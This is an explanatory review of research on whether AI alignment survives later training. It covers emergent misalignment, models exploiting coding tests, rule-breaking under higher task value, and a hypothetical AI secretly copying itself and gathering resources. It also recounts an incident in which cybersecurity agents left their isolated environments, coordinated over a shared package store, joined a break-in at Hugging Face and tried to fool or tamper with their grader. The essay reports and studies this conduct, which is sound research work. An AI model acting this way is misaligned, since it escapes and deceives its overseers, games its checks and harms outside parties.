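A system taught to behave badly in one area can also lose good conduct in others, as in the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. The same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect in models that had learned to exploit coding tests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that they also found that further training to repair the damage worked in chat-like settings but did not carry over to other kinds of task. A system can therefore seem to have recovered in chat while still behaving badly in other tasks.

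Other experiments found that good behaviour lasted. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on AI agents that had safety training followed by training to be helpful. The researchers compared them with agents that had only one kind of training:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

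Suppose agents score 40 after helpfulness training alone, 90 after safety training alone and 80 after both in turn. Persistence is then (80 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.8. In the actual experiments, the safety gains largely persisted for every model tested. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting point can't explain this result, because it was just as strong in the first stage, which changed the models much more.

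A harder test uses deliberately harmful later training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded beneficial traits. The researchers gave both versions harmful training, then measured how far their scores fell on several alignment tests.

| Test | Fall without the earlier reinforcement learning | Fall with it |
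|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with the model's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training gave considerable protection, but its content may not be the reason. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at this stage, and the researchers acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change.

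Kutasov and colleagues followed four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. One had only generic training. The other three had also read documents about Claude's constitution, and two of those had seen carefully chosen conversations as well. The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead, and their alignment continued to improve. Tice and colleagues similarly found that the benefits of reading about well-behaved AIs mostly survived post-training. But the reinforcement learning in the Claude experiment used tasks designed to discourage harm, which is like sending a well-brought-up child to a good school. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would have stayed aligned under training that encouraged harm.

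The results on both sides fit the idea that the amount of earlier teaching matters, as it does in Brennan and colleagues' model. Pretraining is by far the largest stage, and the habits learned there seem the hardest to remove. If the amount does matter, adding good examples to the pretraining text looks more promising than relying on a small amount of training at the end. But these studies used different models, tests and kinds of later training, so nobody can yet say how much bad teaching it would take to undo a given amount of good teaching.

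### When rewards outweigh imitation

Much of the later training that companies add rewards success at tasks such as programming. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes worries that this training may favour temporary kindness over lasting kindness. If it does, the amount of such training matters a great deal.

In a made-up example, 50% of a model's behaviour after pretraining is lastingly kind, 1% is temporarily kind and 49% is neither. RLHF removes the 49%, leaving about 98% lastingly kind and 2% temporarily kind. If each further round of training for success multiplies the odds of temporarily kind behaviour by 1.5, its share rises to 13% after five rounds and 54% after ten. A model could therefore pass every check in the early rounds and be unreliable a few rounds later.

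Nobody knows the real multiplier, and it could be close to 1. Byrnes compares it to an exchange rate at which developers trade trustworthiness for competence, and thinks they can improve the rate. Some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and developers can fix those. Byrnes doubts that they can eliminate the loss of trustworthiness, because a capable system could pursue almost any goal better by secretly copying itself and gathering resources.

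Brennan and colleagues' results with small networks suggest that the kind of training may matter as well as the amount. Some of the networks learned by repeating actions that had earned rewards, which is closer to how developers train models to succeed at tasks. After the human lessons, these networks never broke a firm rule as long as the task was worth no more than in training. One of them, which also practised on its whole history, kept the rules throughout the task-only phase, so by that measure its good conduct lasted better than the counting agent's.

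But before the task-only phase, the researchers had also tested this network on tasks worth twice as much as any it had seen. It broke a firm rule 69% of the time, and a similar network without replay did so 83% of the time. The networks that had learned to predict people's judgements, with no hint about which rules were firm, broke one only 8–9% of the time. Brennan and colleagues recommend testing AI agents in the same way, by keeping the rule fixed and raising the value of the task. A person who has never stolen anything small may still be tempted by a large sum, and an AI system that has been honest in small matters could later face much greater temptations than any in its training.

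### When the company is other AIs

Adults live among people who had upbringings of their own, whereas an AI agent may spend most of its time with other AI agents, sometimes copies of itself. If those agents share its training, they probably share its blind spots, so they are less likely to object when it goes wrong.

Brennan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, each in what was meant to be an isolated environment. The agents found they could all reach the same internal store of software packages and used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded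 the agents. The intended way of completing the task was closed for 30–40% of the targets.

The agents had an automatic grader and many peers under the same pressure. But investigators also recorded some agents that refused or held back, and some that helped others without gaining anything. Nobody has established how the agents acquired any of this behaviour. The grader alone may have been enough to cause the misconduct, and the message board may only have made it easier to organize.

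Models seem to adopt the habits of the group they join, as the newcomer did in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues. That could help if most of the group behaved well, but a newcomer that copies indiscriminately would also copy bad behavior.

Peers can also preserve good conduct only if it survives among them. Brennan and colleagues cite related research by Lo and Zhao in which good behaviour that carried a disadvantage disappeared from a population, and less aligned variants replaced it, unless selection kept rewarding it. They therefore recommend that people keep deciding which AI agents developers copy. Human communities do something similar when neighbours stop lending to someone who never returns anything.

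To find out how much peers matter, researchers could place copies of one well-behaved model in two groups, one honest and one that cheats, and give both groups the same tasks and rewards. They would then need to test each copy alone, because a model that behaves well only among honest peers may not have acquired their values.
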